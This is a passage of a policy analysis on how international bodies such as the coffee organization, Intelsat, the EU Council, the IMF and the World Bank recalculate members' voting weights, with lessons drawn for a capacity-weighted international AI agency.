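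So the formula followed the recorded exports, with the expected delay. But Vietnam's recorded exports are probably far too low. Vietnam is recorded as exporting 8.1 million bags in 2024, well behind Colombia's 12.4 million, whereas Tuoi Tre News names Brazil and Vietnam as that year's leading exporters. Vietnam grows 25 million bags and drinks little of its own coffee, so it would normally export far more than eight million. If it had exported an average of 22 million bags a year, it would have had about 155 votes in 2025/26 instead of 89.

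Incomplete reporting is the most likely explanation. According to the International Coffee Organization (2022), it checks members' figures against other official data and contacts a member when it finds a major discrepancy. But its yearly compliance score measures only whether the data are complete and on time, not their quality, according to its *Report on compliance with the provision of statistical data* (2025).

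A member has little reason to correct an underestimate, because more votes mean higher dues. Arrears listed in the International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026) work out at £1,216 per vote for several members. At that rate, the missing 66 votes would cost Vietnam about £80,000 a year. Linking votes to dues discourages members from exaggerating their trade. It also makes losing votes easier to accept, because the member's dues fall too. A member of an AI agency might gladly pay much more than this for votes on inspections or limits on training, so dues would do less to stop it from exaggerating its capacity.

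### Export quotas and the breakdown of 1989

For much of its history the coffee agreement also allocated export quotas, which were worth far more than votes. The quotas limited how much coffee each exporting member could sell, which kept supply close to estimated demand and so supported the price. They were the agreement's main feature at the start, as Bilder describes for the 1962 treaty in *The International Coffee Agreement*.

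Members had to bargain over export quotas, and by the late 1980s the division no longer matched what buyers wanted. The United States and several Central American exporters wanted a larger share for the milder coffees that were gaining popularity, while Brazil resisted a cut in its own share. Exporters were also selling surplus coffee cheaply to countries outside the agreement. In July 1989 the members failed to agree on a new division and suspended the quotas, and prices fell sharply. The quotas never returned, but the Organization and its weighted votes survived.

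The contrast suggests that a formula can spare members a dispute that bargaining cannot settle. But a smaller quota directly cut a country's export earnings, while a smaller vote reduces its influence over a body that now mainly publishes statistics and runs projects, so members might have fought just as hard over a quota formula. An AI agency that only collected information would resemble today's coffee organization. If it rationed large training runs or divided up compute, it would be closer to the one that broke down in 1989, and its votes would matter more because they would help decide the rations.

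### A new formula needs a new treaty

The 2007 formula counts bags of coffee regardless of their value. The 2022 agreement would allocate half of each side's non-basic votes by volume and half by value, again using four-year averages. According to the Global Coffee Report (2022), the aim was a system that better reflects how the coffee trade works and shares its costs more fairly.

The new formula would shift votes from exporters of cheap coffee to exporters of expensive coffee. For example, a country with 20% of exports by volume and 14% by value, on a side with 42 members, has 163 votes under the old formula and would have 139 under the new one. Vietnam would probably lose votes because it mainly grows robusta, which usually sells for less than arabica.

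The new treaty also separates dues from votes. It bases dues on a country's total coffee trade, exports plus imports, so a large exporter that also imports coffee would pay for both without getting votes for both.

The Council adopted the agreement in June 2022, but it was still not in force in March 2026. It needs ratification by governments with two-thirds of the exporters' votes and two-thirds of the importers' votes. On 24 March 2026, the governments that had ratified held 28.3% of the exporters' votes and 16.7% of the importers', according to the International Coffee Organization (2026). Members have extended the old treaty until February 2028, according to the European Parliament's *International Coffee Agreement 2022*, and it still determined the votes for 2025/26.

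The importers cannot reach two-thirds without the EU, which holds 66.6% of their votes. The EU decided in February 2026 to sign, and its delegate expected ratification by the end of the year, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026). Brazil, with 27.4% of the exporters' votes, is nearly as important, because the other exporters that have signed would hold only 55.5% even if they all ratified.

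The ratification count uses votes fixed in June 2022, though trade has changed since. Vietnam's approval in March 2026 therefore counted for 15.3% of the exporters' votes, although its current weight was below 10%. Freezing the votes gives governments a fixed target, but it also means that whether a new formula takes effect depends on old weights.

Members seem more worried about money than votes. At the working group's meeting in February 2026, Brazil's delegate asked how the changes would affect contributions and said that countries were not prepared to pay more. The group has a proposal to help some exporting and developing members whose contributions would rise. The meeting's report records no objection to the new voting formula.

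Brazil also questioned a review of the factors that convert processed coffee into its equivalent in green beans. A kilogram of soluble coffee, for instance, counts as 2.6 kilograms of green beans. These factors affect each country's measured trade and therefore its votes, but the Council can change them without a new treaty. An AI agency that counted compute would need similar factors to compare old chips with new ones. It would have to update them often, and each update would shift votes between countries even if no one had built a new data centre.

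The 2022 agreement would make the next change of formula somewhat easier. The Council could propose an amendment, which would take effect once governments with two-thirds of the votes on each side had accepted it. A government that did not accept in time, including an incumbent outvoted on a new formula, would cease to be a party unless the Council decided otherwise. The EU could block any amendment with its 666 votes on the importers' side, though the cap leaves it just short of the two-thirds needed to approve one for that side alone.

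### Intelsat: shares that followed use

Intelsat began in 1964 with negotiated investment shares. The United States, represented by the private company Comsat, held 61%, Western European countries 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia the remaining 8.5%. Later members could take up to 17% in total, with every founder giving up the same proportion of its share. The American share therefore could not fall below 50.6% (0.83 × 61%), however heavily other countries used the satellites.

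The voting rule gave the United States a veto but did not let it act alone. Forethought explains that important decisions needed the US votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least one European member. After 60 days the additional requirement dropped to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia.

The founders had agreed to replace these arrangements, and negotiations began in 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and tied each member's investment share to its use of the network. Intelsat measured use by what a member had paid for satellite capacity over six months and recalculated the shares every year. On average, the shares in force lagged about nine months behind the use they reflected, compared with more than three years for coffee votes.

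Votes on Intelsat's board followed investment shares up to a cap of 40%. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors, as the board's members were called. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. Because of the second route, the United States needed allies to block a decision even when it held 40%, enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. It had given up its veto in the negotiations, so it did not lose one when its share later fell below one-third.

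The American share fell from a little over half in the early 1970s to about a quarter by the early 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s. American use of the satellites grew over this period, but use by other countries grew faster. No member had to negotiate for the votes it gained from this growth.

The United States also received payment as its share declined. A share in Intelsat was part-ownership of the satellites, so at each recalculation, members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell for the capital they gave up. The payments covered the value of the investment but not the lost influence, though they still made the changes easier to accept.

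Intelsat also had better data than the coffee organization, because it sold the capacity itself and could calculate use from its bills. A joint AI project that rented compute to its members could do the same. An inspectorate could not, because companies and governments would own the data centres. It would have to rely on their reports or its own inspections. Intelsat's formula also excluded satellites and cables outside its network. A joint AI project that used the same formula would give a country no votes for the chips it made or the data centres it ran at home.

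## Before and after: bodies that replaced bargained votes with a calculation

The coffee organization's yearly tables show that a formula can take votes from a large member, but not how the same members would behave without a formula. The Council of the EU and the US House of Representatives allow a more direct comparison, because each relied on bargained votes for decades before tying them to population counts.

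### The Nice votes

In the Council of the EU, national ministers pass most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. Member states used to renegotiate their Council votes when new countries joined, and the votes stayed fixed between enlargements even when populations changed. West Germany had 10 votes, the same as France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Germany still had 10 after reunification in 1990 added about 16 million people to its population.

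EU governments negotiated the Treaty of Nice in 2000 to prepare for new members from Central and Eastern Europe. The treaty kept the four largest members equal, raising each from 10 votes to 29, and gave 27 each to Spain and, once it joined, Poland, according to DW's *Treaty of Nice* (2002). Governments bargained over these numbers without a formula, so Germany had only two more votes than Poland despite having twice the population.

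Most decisions needed a majority of the member states and about 74% of the votes, which by 2014 meant 260 out of 352. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 11 October 2004* (2004), any member could also ask for a check that the supporting states made up at least 62% of the EU's population. Ratliff (2014), in *Math 217 Voting Theory*, notes that proposals that passed the first two tests almost always passed this one.

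The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these tests with the present rule, which requires the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A blocking minority based on population must include at least four members, so Germany, France and Italy cannot stop a law alone even though they have about 47% of the EU's people. The table compares the two systems using 2015 populations. It also shows what fraction each member could supply of the smallest blocking minority, which is 93 votes under Nice and 35% of the population under Lisbon.

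| Member | Share of Nice votes | Share of population | Fraction of a Nice blocking minority | Fraction of a Lisbon blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.2% | 15.9% | 31% | 45% |
| France | 8.2% | 13.0% | 31% | 37% |
| Spain | 7.7% | 9.2% | 29% | 26% |
| Poland | 7.7% | 7.5% | 29% | 21% |

Poland's voting weight hardly changed, but it lost much of its ability to block decisions. It needed more allies than before, while Germany needed fewer.

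### The fight over the Lisbon rule

The dispute began with a draft constitution for the EU, which would have let half the member states pass a law if they had 60% of the population. Spain and Poland rejected this at a summit in Brussels in December 2003, and the talks collapsed. The following year governments settled on 55% of member states and 65% of the population, which made laws easier to block. French and Dutch voters then rejected the constitution, and governments began work on the treaty they later signed in Lisbon.

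A new Polish government reopened the question. Its predecessor had accepted the population rule as part of a package, as Real Instituto Elcano's *Poland and Voting in the Council* explains, but the new government argued that reopening the treaty entitled every member to challenge the parts it disliked. Poland proposed votes in proportion to the square root of population, and its prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, said the government was "ready to die" for the square root, Taylor (2007) reported. In theory, square-root voting gives citizens of different countries roughly equal influence, because a single voter is less likely to swing an election in a large country. Poland's weight would have been 69% of Germany's, compared with 93% under Nice and 47% under the population rule.

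The efficiency of the Nice rules was probably a minor issue. *Is the Double Majority Really Double* argues that critics had greatly exaggerated the rules' faults and that the debate was mainly about the balance of power between large and small states.

Poland dropped its proposal for square-root voting in exchange for a delay. In June 2007 governments agreed to keep the Nice votes until November 2014. During a further transition period, described in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 9 December 2014* (2014), any member could ask for a vote under the Nice rules. This option ended on 31 March 2017.

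Poland also obtained a way to delay decisions, known as the Ioannina mechanism after the Greek city where governments had agreed an earlier version. Members that fall short of a blocking minority can ask the Council to keep negotiating for a reasonable time before it votes. During the transition they needed three-quarters of the population required to block a decision. Since April 2017 they have needed 55% of it, or just over 19% of the EU's population, slightly more than Germany has. The other members can still outvote them, but the Council cannot weaken the mechanism until national leaders have discussed the change and reached consensus.

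The quarrel had faded by the time the new rule took effect in 2014. *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, a commentary from the campaign group Transport & Environment, remarked on the lack of recent newspaper coverage.

The transition ended more than thirteen years after the failed summit. The delay hardly dated the new rule, because national shares of the EU's population change slowly. Shares of AI capacity can change much faster, so if an AI agency offered incumbents a similar delay, its weights could be badly outdated for most of that time.

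### The yearly population update

The Council's rules of procedure require it to replace its table of populations every 1 January, using the data that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had available on the previous 30 September. The members still have to adopt the new table by a formal act, but the rules leave them no discretion over the numbers.

The European Commission forwarded Eurostat's figures for the 2026 table on 14 October 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025). A working group of national officials agreed on the text on 4 November, and the Council adopted it without debate on 17 November. A simple majority of member states can change the rules of procedure, so a few large countries losing voting weight could not block the update. If the Council refused to act, a member state could take the Council to the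 EU's Court of Justice.

The schedule leaves some room for delay. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2021) records that the working group agreed on the text only on 20 December 2021, twelve days before it was due to apply. The tables for 2015 to 2020 each had an end date, so a missed deadline could have left the Council without valid figures. More recent tables have only a start date, so the old figures would presumably continue if the Council missed the deadline.

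*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the EU, 2025) gives the figures for 2026, which differ very little from the 2025 figures in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2024/3231* (Council of the EU, 2024).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.49% | 18.47% |
| France | 15.17% | 15.18% |
| Italy | 13.23% | 13.19% |
| Spain | 10.78% | 10.86% |
| Poland | 8.33% | 8.29% |
| EU population | 451,028,881 | 452,162,974 |
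| 65% threshold | 293,168,773 | 293,905,933 |

Rounded to two decimal places, nine members' shares rose, nine fell and nine stayed the same. Spain's increase of 0.08 percentage points was the largest change. The 2026 table uses populations at the start of 2025, so the figures are on average about 18 months old when members vote.

The Council did not appear to have published its decision for 2027 by early December 2026. This would not be unusual, since it adopted the 2025 table on 17 December 2024. Eurostat's *EU population continued to grow in 2025* (2026) estimates that the EU had 452.0 million people on 1 January 2026, so the threshold for 2027 will probably be close to 294 million. The exact number is hard to predict because the voting table does not always match Eurostat's general statistics. For example, the July 2026 release implies about 451.3 million people at the start of 2025, roughly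 900,000 fewer than the voting table for that date.

Leaving aside changes in membership, the largest change in any member's share in a single year between 2015 and 2026 was 0.23 points, when Germany fell from 18.72% in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) to 18.49% in 2025. Germany's recorded population dropped by about 912,000, probably because the country's 2022 census found about 1.4 million fewer people than official estimates had suggested. The next largest change was Italy's fall from 13.58% in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2020) to 13.38% a year later. Italy's recorded population fell by about a million, too many for ordinary demographic change, so this was probably a statistical correction as well. In an AI agency, a country could similarly lose votes suddenly, without any change in its actual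 capacity, if an inspection found fewer chips than it had registered.

A change of a quarter of a percentage point can affect a decision. In 2024, Germany, Italy, Greece and Croatia together had 35.13% of the EU's population, enough to block a law. In 2025 they had 34.89%, which was not enough. But when the figures were updated, nobody could know whether those four countries would ever oppose the same law without a fifth. A loss this small is hard to connect with any particular defeat, so a government has little reason to risk goodwill by resisting it. Members also have no veto to lose, and the update does not change the other half of the rule, which counts Germany and Malta as one state each. Agence Europe reported the ambassadors' approval of the 2025 figures in a news brief, *Updating of EU Member States' population figures for calculating qualified majority voting* (2024).

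When the United Kingdom left in 2020, Germany's share rose from 16.13% to 18.54%, about ten times as much as in any update from new data. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/2209* (2019) contained two tables, one with the United Kingdom and one to apply from the day after it left. No one had to negotiate over the departing member's weight, and every remaining member's share increased. An AI agency could also prepare a second table before a member withdraws.

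The EU's experience is good evidence that automatic recalculation can handle small changes that bargaining ignores. Reunified Germany waited 24 years for a voting weight that matched its population, whereas the yearly table now includes changes as small as a hundredth of a percentage point. The yearly updates have been calm, but they are much weaker evidence about large changes. When the Lisbon rule replaced the Nice votes, Germany's weight rose by 7.7 points, more than thirty times the largest yearly change since, and members had fought over that switch for years. No member has had to accept losing several points at each update. A member that lost votes would also find it harder to leave the EU than a new AI agency, because it would give up much of its access to the single market.

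Members still have reason to argue over the data. When the EU revised its law on population statistics, whom to count was one of the most politically and technically sensitive questions, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to an agreement* (2025). Voting was probably only one reason, since these statistics have many other uses. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2025/2458* (2025) counts people where they usually live, whatever their citizenship, and excludes citizens who live abroad. Governments supply the figures themselves, and only revisions that reach the Commission before 1 September count for the next year's votes. A fixed cut-off like this prevents late corrections from reopening the figures, but it leaves a known error in place for a year.

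### The European Central Bank's capital key

The European Central Bank (ECB) has used a formula since its founding in 1998, so it has no earlier period of bargained shares for comparison. It recalculates shares less often than the Council does, and its recalculations also move money between members.

The EU's national central banks own the ECB. Each bank's share, set by the capital key, is the average of its country's shares of the EU's population and GDP. The central bank of a country with 10% of the population and 14% of GDP would have a 12% share. The ECB resets the key every five years and whenever a national central bank joins or leaves (ECB, *Capital subscription*, 2024). The European Commission supplies the data.

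The latest regular reset took effect on 1 January 2024, under the ECB's *Decision (EU) 2023/2811 of the European Central Bank* (2023). Seventeen central banks gained shares and nine lost them, including those of France, Italy and Spain, according to the Bundesbank's *ECB to apply new capital key from 1 January*. The central banks then transferred capital among themselves to match the new key. One percentage point of the ECB's €10.8 billion in capital is about €108 million. As at Intelsat, an owner whose share shrinks gets part of its investment back.

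However, the key seldom determines votes. When the ECB sets interest rates, each governor whose turn it is to vote has one vote, regardless of the key. The five largest euro countries share four votes, and the other countries share eleven. Central Banking's *ECB adopts new capital key* reported that the reset left these arrangements unchanged.

The ECB's statute weights votes by the capital key only for a few financial questions: the bank's capital and the key itself, the foreign reserves that central banks transfer to it, and the division of income, profits and losses. Some of these decisions require two-thirds of the capital and at least half of the shareholders. Interest rates are not among these questions, so the record can't show whether France or Italy would accept a formula that reduced its say over them. But an AI agency could limit what is at stake in a recalculation in the same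 way, by using capacity-weighted votes for its budget and a different rule for inspections or limits on training.

### The US House after the 1920 census

In the US House of Representatives, a state has one vote for each of its seats. The Constitution requires a census every ten years and a division of seats by population, but it does not say what happens if Congress fails to divide them. Congress usually passed a new law after each census, and it often enlarged the House to avoid taking seats from states. A state whose population grew slowly could then lose voting weight without any of its representatives losing their jobs. After the 1910 census, Congress chose 433 seats, a size at which no state lost any, and Arizona and New Mexico later brought the total to 435.

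The 1920 census found that, for the first time, more Americans lived in towns and cities than in the countryside. To keep any state from losing seats, Congress would have had to enlarge the House to 483. The House rejected this and in January 1921 passed a bill that redivided the existing 435 seats, but the Senate did not act on it. Several later attempts also failed.

Opponents said that the census, which began in January, had missed farm workers who had left for the winter or moved away during the war. Some did not want to count immigrants without citizenship. Statisticians also disagreed about how to round fractions of a seat. Opponents didn't have to win any of these arguments, because the seat allocation based on the 1910 census stayed in force as long as Congress passed nothing.

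Those seats remained in use through the 1930 elections. By then California had about 4.6% of the population but only 2.5% of the seats. The delay also distorted presidential elections, since a state's electoral votes depend partly on its seats in the House.

In June 1929, with another census approaching, Congress passed a law requiring the president to report the new population figures and a calculated division of the existing number of seats. The calculated division would now take effect unless Congress passed a different one during that session.

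After the 1930 census, 27 House seats moved between states. California went from 11 seats to 20, while 21 states lost at least one. Before the change, those 21 states held 210 of the 435 House seats, eight short of a majority, and 42 of the 96 Senate seats, seven short. Under the old procedure, they would have needed only a few allies in either chamber to stop a new law. The 1929 law meant they needed a majority in both chambers, and normally the president's signature, to stop the calculated result. The redistribution, the largest in decades, went ahead.

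The 1929 law also gave rural politicians something by leaving out an earlier requirement that districts within a state have roughly equal populations. Rural members controlled many state legislatures, which could therefore keep giving rural voters more representatives per person than city voters. This probably made the loss of seats easier to accept, much as the long transition did for Poland.

Of the bodies compared here, the House gives the clearest evidence that the default matters. Its members, measure of population and total number of seats were the same before and after 1929, but if Congress did not act, seats were now reallocated automatically instead of staying as they were. Still, Congress had reapportioned seats after all thirteen censuses before 1920, so its failure after that year's census does not show that bargaining usually fails. Congress had made many of the earlier bargains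 easier by enlarging the House, an option not open to an agency that divides up 100% of the votes. American states also could not leave the country over a lost seat or keep census takers out, whereas members of an AI agency could withdraw or refuse inspections.

The law also left Congress free to change the formula. An 1850 law had already delegated the arithmetic to the Secretary of the Interior, but Congress added seats for eight states after the 1860 census and then went back to passing new laws. After the 1940 census, the choice of rounding method decided whether one seat went to Michigan or Arkansas. The existing method, which rounded a state's entitlement up from six seats to seven at 6.5, gave the seat to Michigan. The alternative, which rounded up at the square root of 6 × 7, or about 6.48, gave it to Arkansas, a reliably Democratic state. The Democratic majority switched to the alternative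 in 1941.

The same law made the new method permanent and removed the waiting period in which Congress could substitute its own division. Every reapportionment since has used it. After the 2020 census, New York lost a seat it would have kept with 89 more residents, and the calculated result still took effect. Congress could change the method again by ordinary law.

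## Negotiated reviews at the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank use their formulas only as benchmarks, so votes shift only when members holding a large majority of the votes agree. The IMF last shifted votes between members in 2016. In 2020 the World Bank's members failed to agree on a shift, and they failed again in a review whose report came out in April 2026.

### The IMF's formula

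An IMF member's quota determines how much money it must contribute, most of its votes, how much it can normally borrow and how much it receives when the IMF creates new reserve assets. The formula for calculated quota shares dates from 2008 and starts with a score:

*score = 0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R*.

*Y* is the member's share of world GDP, with GDP weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. *O* is its share of openness (payments to and receipts from other countries), *V* is its share of the variability of receipts and capital flows, and *R* is its share of official reserves. The IMF then raises the scores to the power of 0.95 to narrow the gaps between them, and rescales them to add up to 100%.

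Suppose a country has 17% of world output at market rates and 20% at purchasing power parity. Its GDP share is 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 20, or 18.2%. If it has 10% of openness, 10% of variability and 25% of reserves, its score is 14.9%. The choice of variables favours some regions over others. For example, openness includes trade between France and Germany but not between California and Texas.

China's calculated share is roughly 14% on recent data, more than twice its actual quota of 6.40%. Japan's quota is slightly larger, at 6.47%, although its economy is far smaller. The United States also has a calculated share of around 14%, but its actual quota is 17.4%, which gives it 16.5% of the votes.

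The United States would lose its veto over quota changes, which need 85% of the votes, if its quota share fell below about 15.8%. Adopting the calculated shares in full would therefore end that veto, a much bigger loss than the three points of voting weight.

The IMF's treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, as the IMF (2026) notes in its principles for reform. The governors, who represent the member states, have to propose a change only if they think one is appropriate, and each member must consent before its own quota changes.

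The IMF (2025) lists a data update for every year from 2012 to 2025, but votes moved between members on a large scale only once in that time, so the data are not what delays the reviews. The Council of the EU, by contrast, updates its members' weights every year.

### What the reviews since 2006 changed

| Decision | Agreed | Change in quota shares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective increases | September 2006 | Four members gained | In force within months |
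| 2008 reform | April 2008 | 54 members received extra increases | In force March 2011 |
| Fourteenth review | December 2010 | More than 6 points moved to under-represented members | In force January 2016 |
| Fifteenth review | February 2020 | None | Closed without an increase |
| Sixteenth review | December 2023 | None, because every quota rises by 50% | Not in force in October 2026 |

Bargaining can produce a large shift, as it did in the IMF's 2010 package. The package doubled total quotas and raised China's share from 4.0% to 6.4%, while the American share fell only from 17.7% to 17.4%, which preserved the US veto. Doubling the total made the losses easier to accept. If a member has 10 of 100 units of quota and the total rises to 200, it can receive 6 more units and still drop to 8% of the total, so it has less influence but can borrow more. An AI agency that allocated computing time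 could likewise give members more of it as the total grew, even as their voting shares fell. An agency that allocated only votes would have nothing else to offer the members who lost influence.

Members had hoped to bring the package into force by October 2012. However, the quota increases could not begin without another part of the package, a treaty amendment on the IMF's Executive Board, which also needed 85% of the votes. The US Congress did not approve the package until December 2015, so China and the other rising members waited more than five years for votes that the American government had already agreed to give them.

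The IMF's fifteenth quota review was due in 2015 but finished more than four years late. The United States opposed a quota increase, so members instead expanded the IMF's standby credit lines, which gave it more money to lend without changing any member's voting share.

The sixteenth review produced a quota increase but no realignment of quota shares. According to the IMF (2023), governors with 92.86% of the votes approved the increase. The United States must have been among them, since the other members together have only 83.5%. But the increase also requires the written consent of members with 85% of quotas, and the American government needs approval from Congress before it can consent.

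The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists 132 members, with 72.78% of quotas, that had consented by 29 October 2025. The United States was not among them, and even if every other member had consented, the total would have been only about 82.6%. A second condition, the consent of lenders that provide 90% of the standby credit lines, also depended on the United States.

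In May 2026 the IMF's Executive Board extended the deadline for consenting to quota increases by another six months, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). On 14 October the US Treasury was still seeking congressional approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The board can extend the deadline as often as it wants, so missing one neither cancels the increase nor forces a decision.

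This approval has almost no effect on voting weights, because a uniform increase leaves the shares of all consenting members in the same proportion to one another. Only a member that fails to take up its increase loses weight. If a member with 1% of quotas stayed at its old quota while everyone else's rose by half, its share would fall to about 0.67%. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent in October 2025.

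An AI agency could face the same delay if every update needed ratification at home. A government might vote for new weights that its legislature then refused to approve. A treaty can avoid this by having legislatures approve the formula once, when they ratify the treaty, as members of the coffee agreement do.

### From options to principles

When the governors approved the uniform increase, they left realignment for the next review. They asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025. Ministers then moved the date to spring 2026 and asked for a set of principles instead, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank.

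The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles, named after a town in Saudi Arabia. The Executive Board considered them on 6 April 2026, and the committee of ministers that guides the IMF endorsed them on 17 April, according to the chair's statement (IMF, 2026). The Bretton Woods Project (2026) notes that the ministers failed for the eighth time to agree on a joint statement.

Under the principles, changes in quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the poorest members and not be excessive for any member in a single review. Quota formulas should guide these changes, along with any other considerations members find relevant. The principles do not define how much change is excessive or set a date by which any member should gain votes.

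IMF members have agreed to work on a new quota formula because they disagree about whether the 2008 one still meets the standards set for it. Under those standards, a formula should be simple, fit the several purposes of quotas, use good data and produce results that are broadly acceptable to members. The last standard lets a member that dislikes its result cite that result as evidence that the formula is unsuitable. An AI agency that wanted its formula to survive such disputes would do better to judge it by the quality of its measurements than by who gains.

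The seventeenth review is due by December 2028. In October 2026 the United States said that any realignment should use a new formula and that future reviews should start from whether the IMF needs more money. The Treasury also said the IMF had enough money at the time. If the United States holds to these positions, a realignment would have to wait for a new formula and probably for a shortage of funds, and it would still need American consent.

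### The World Bank's 2025 review

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, has a simpler formula than the IMF. It gives GDP a weight of 80% and contributions to the International Development Association, the bank's fund for poor countries, a weight of 20%. It then compresses the results, as the IMF's formula does. A country with 18% of world GDP and 3% of the contributions would score 15% before compression. A country with 3% of GDP and 10% of the contributions would score 4.4%, nearly half of it from contributions.

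Reviews take place every five years, but they don't have to change shares. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) compares each member's actual share with its calculated one. It finds that 45 members, which together hold 47.5% of the shares, are under-represented and 144 are over-represented.

Issuing new shares to correct this takes 75% of the votes. Even if all 45 under-represented members voted in favour, they would need more than half of the votes held by the other 144. Some of those are small, poor countries that the bank's rules would protect from losing voting weight, but the large incumbents among them would have to vote to reduce their own.

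The bank's staff presented 17 simulations to find an allocation that enough members could accept. The largest involved issuing 250,000 new shares, and the smallest involved distributing 5,000 that might be left over from earlier increases. The bank has roughly 2.6 million shares, so dividing 250,000 more according to the formula would close only about 9% of the gap between each member's current share and its calculated share. A country with 6% of the shares and a calculated share of 12% would rise to about 6.5%.

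Targeted share issues use shares more efficiently. In one simulation, 30,000 shares went only to under-represented members. If the same country received a third of them, it would rise from 6% to 6.3%, more than half the gain from the larger issue with about an eighth as many shares. Targeting also makes the winners more obvious, which may explain why smaller issues were no easier to agree on.

Another simulation raised basic votes from 5.55% to 8% of the total. The voting weight of a small country with 0.05% of the shares would have risen from 0.077% to 0.088%. Support for an increase fell short of the 85% needed to amend the bank's treaty, a threshold that lets the United States block amendments alone. A member with 15.5% of the votes, close to the American level in recent years, would have dropped to 15.1%, barely enough to keep that veto.

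The review therefore produced no new shares or additional basic votes. The 2020 review had also produced no new shares. Members agreed on smaller measures to give borrowing countries more say, such as a working group on low-income countries and five more places in a secondment programme for their officials. In its spring statement, the Development Committee (2026) recorded that ministers had acknowledged the report. Developing countries were already looking to the leftover shares and the 2030 review, according to the G-24's *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2026).

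The report itself warns that gaps become harder to fix as they grow, which is an argument against waiting until 2030. Each failed review increases the votes that incumbents must give up in the next one, so they have more reason to block it.

Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, argue that much of the resistance comes from rivalry between particular countries. They draw on policy documents and more than a dozen interviews with bank staff and board members. In their account, the United States resists a substantial increase in China's votes, Japan does not want China to overtake it, and European countries want to keep their individual seats on the board.

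The board rarely takes votes. Its chair listens to the discussion and decides whether there is a consensus, but everyone knows how many votes each speaker has. Governments also treat their voting weights as a measure of their standing against rivals, so a member might fight over a tenth of a percentage point even if that fraction would never decide an outcome. In an AI agency, the most contested recalculation may be the one in which China passes the United States or a Gulf state passes a European one.

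### The right to keep a share

World Bank shareholders have another defence, pre-emptive rights. When the bank issues new shares, its treaty lets each member buy enough to keep its existing proportion. Suppose a member owns 10 of 100 shares and the bank issues 20 more. The member can buy two and stay at 10%. Its stake falls to 8.3% only if it lets others buy all 20.

Vestergaard and Wade argue that this lets any shareholder veto a reduction in its relative share. IMF members have weaker protection, because a member can refuse a change in its own quota but has no right to a matching increase when other members' quotas rise.

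However, keeping a share of the votes costs money, and an offer of shares does not help a country that can't pay for them. Members had until 16 April 2026 to buy the shares they were allotted in a capital increase agreed in 2018. As the deadline approached, some board members raised concerns about tight budgets and a complicated purchase process. So rising members may end up with fewer votes than they negotiated.

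Pre-emptive rights would matter in a joint AI project that sold equity, such as the "Intelsat for AGI" that Forethought proposes. If every founder could buy enough of each new issue to keep its percentage, later members would gain votes only when founders chose not to buy. The founders with the most money would be the hardest to dilute, even if much of the compute moved elsewhere. Intelsat instead made members sell part of their holdings when their share of the network's use fell.

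### When institutions adapt

The United States has had a veto at the IMF throughout this period, so the veto cannot explain why some reviews redistributed votes and others did not. Political scientists have tried to explain the difference by what rising states can do if they are refused more votes.

Phillip Lipscy argues in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) that an institution adapts more readily when its members have good alternatives to it. A country that wants a development loan can turn to regional banks, bilateral aid or private lenders. A country in a financial crisis has fewer substitutes for the IMF, which is more useful because nearly every country belongs to it. Dissatisfied members can therefore put more pressure on the World Bank than on the IMF.

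The two lenders make a good comparison because they began together in 1944, have almost the same members and both weight votes mainly by economic size. Lipscy found in a statistical analysis that shares at the World Bank followed changes in members' economies more closely than shares at the IMF did. Japan, for example, became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach joint second place at the IMF until the early 1990s.

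The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of alternatives, because the voting rules also differ. IMF quota changes need 85% of the votes and new World Bank shares need 75%, so the United States can block only the IMF changes on its own. The World Bank's latest reviews also fit the argument less well. China helped found two new development banks in the mid-2010s, which should have increased the pressure on the World Bank. Members agreed on a modest shift in voting power in 2018, but the reviews of 2020 and 2025 both failed.

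*Imperfect adaptation* (Bernhard Zangl and co-authors, 2016) uses case studies to compare how rising powers sought more influence in the IMF and the World Trade Organization (WTO), and what the established powers conceded. It finds that both institutions adapted incompletely, and that concessions depended on whether rising powers could credibly threaten to undermine the institution.

At the WTO, Brazil and India gained places in the small group of countries that led trade negotiations. The organization decides by consensus and has no weighted votes to recalculate, so the other members could admit them by inviting them to meetings. At the IMF, new quotas for rising powers needed 85% of the vote and the approval of national legislatures. This difference in formal rules probably accounts for part of the contrast. A few well-chosen cases can show how threats work, but not how often they succeed.

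Both studies suggest that a negotiated review in an AI agency would move votes mainly towards states that could do without the agency. China's chip production would strengthen its position, and the World AI Cooperation Organization gives it another forum. A Gulf state that depended on imported American chips could less credibly threaten to leave, even if its share of the world's data centres grew faster. The strength of such a threat would also depend on the agency's task. A country could replace a joint laboratory with a rival project, but a rival inspectorate would be little help in inspecting data centres whose owners had not joined it.

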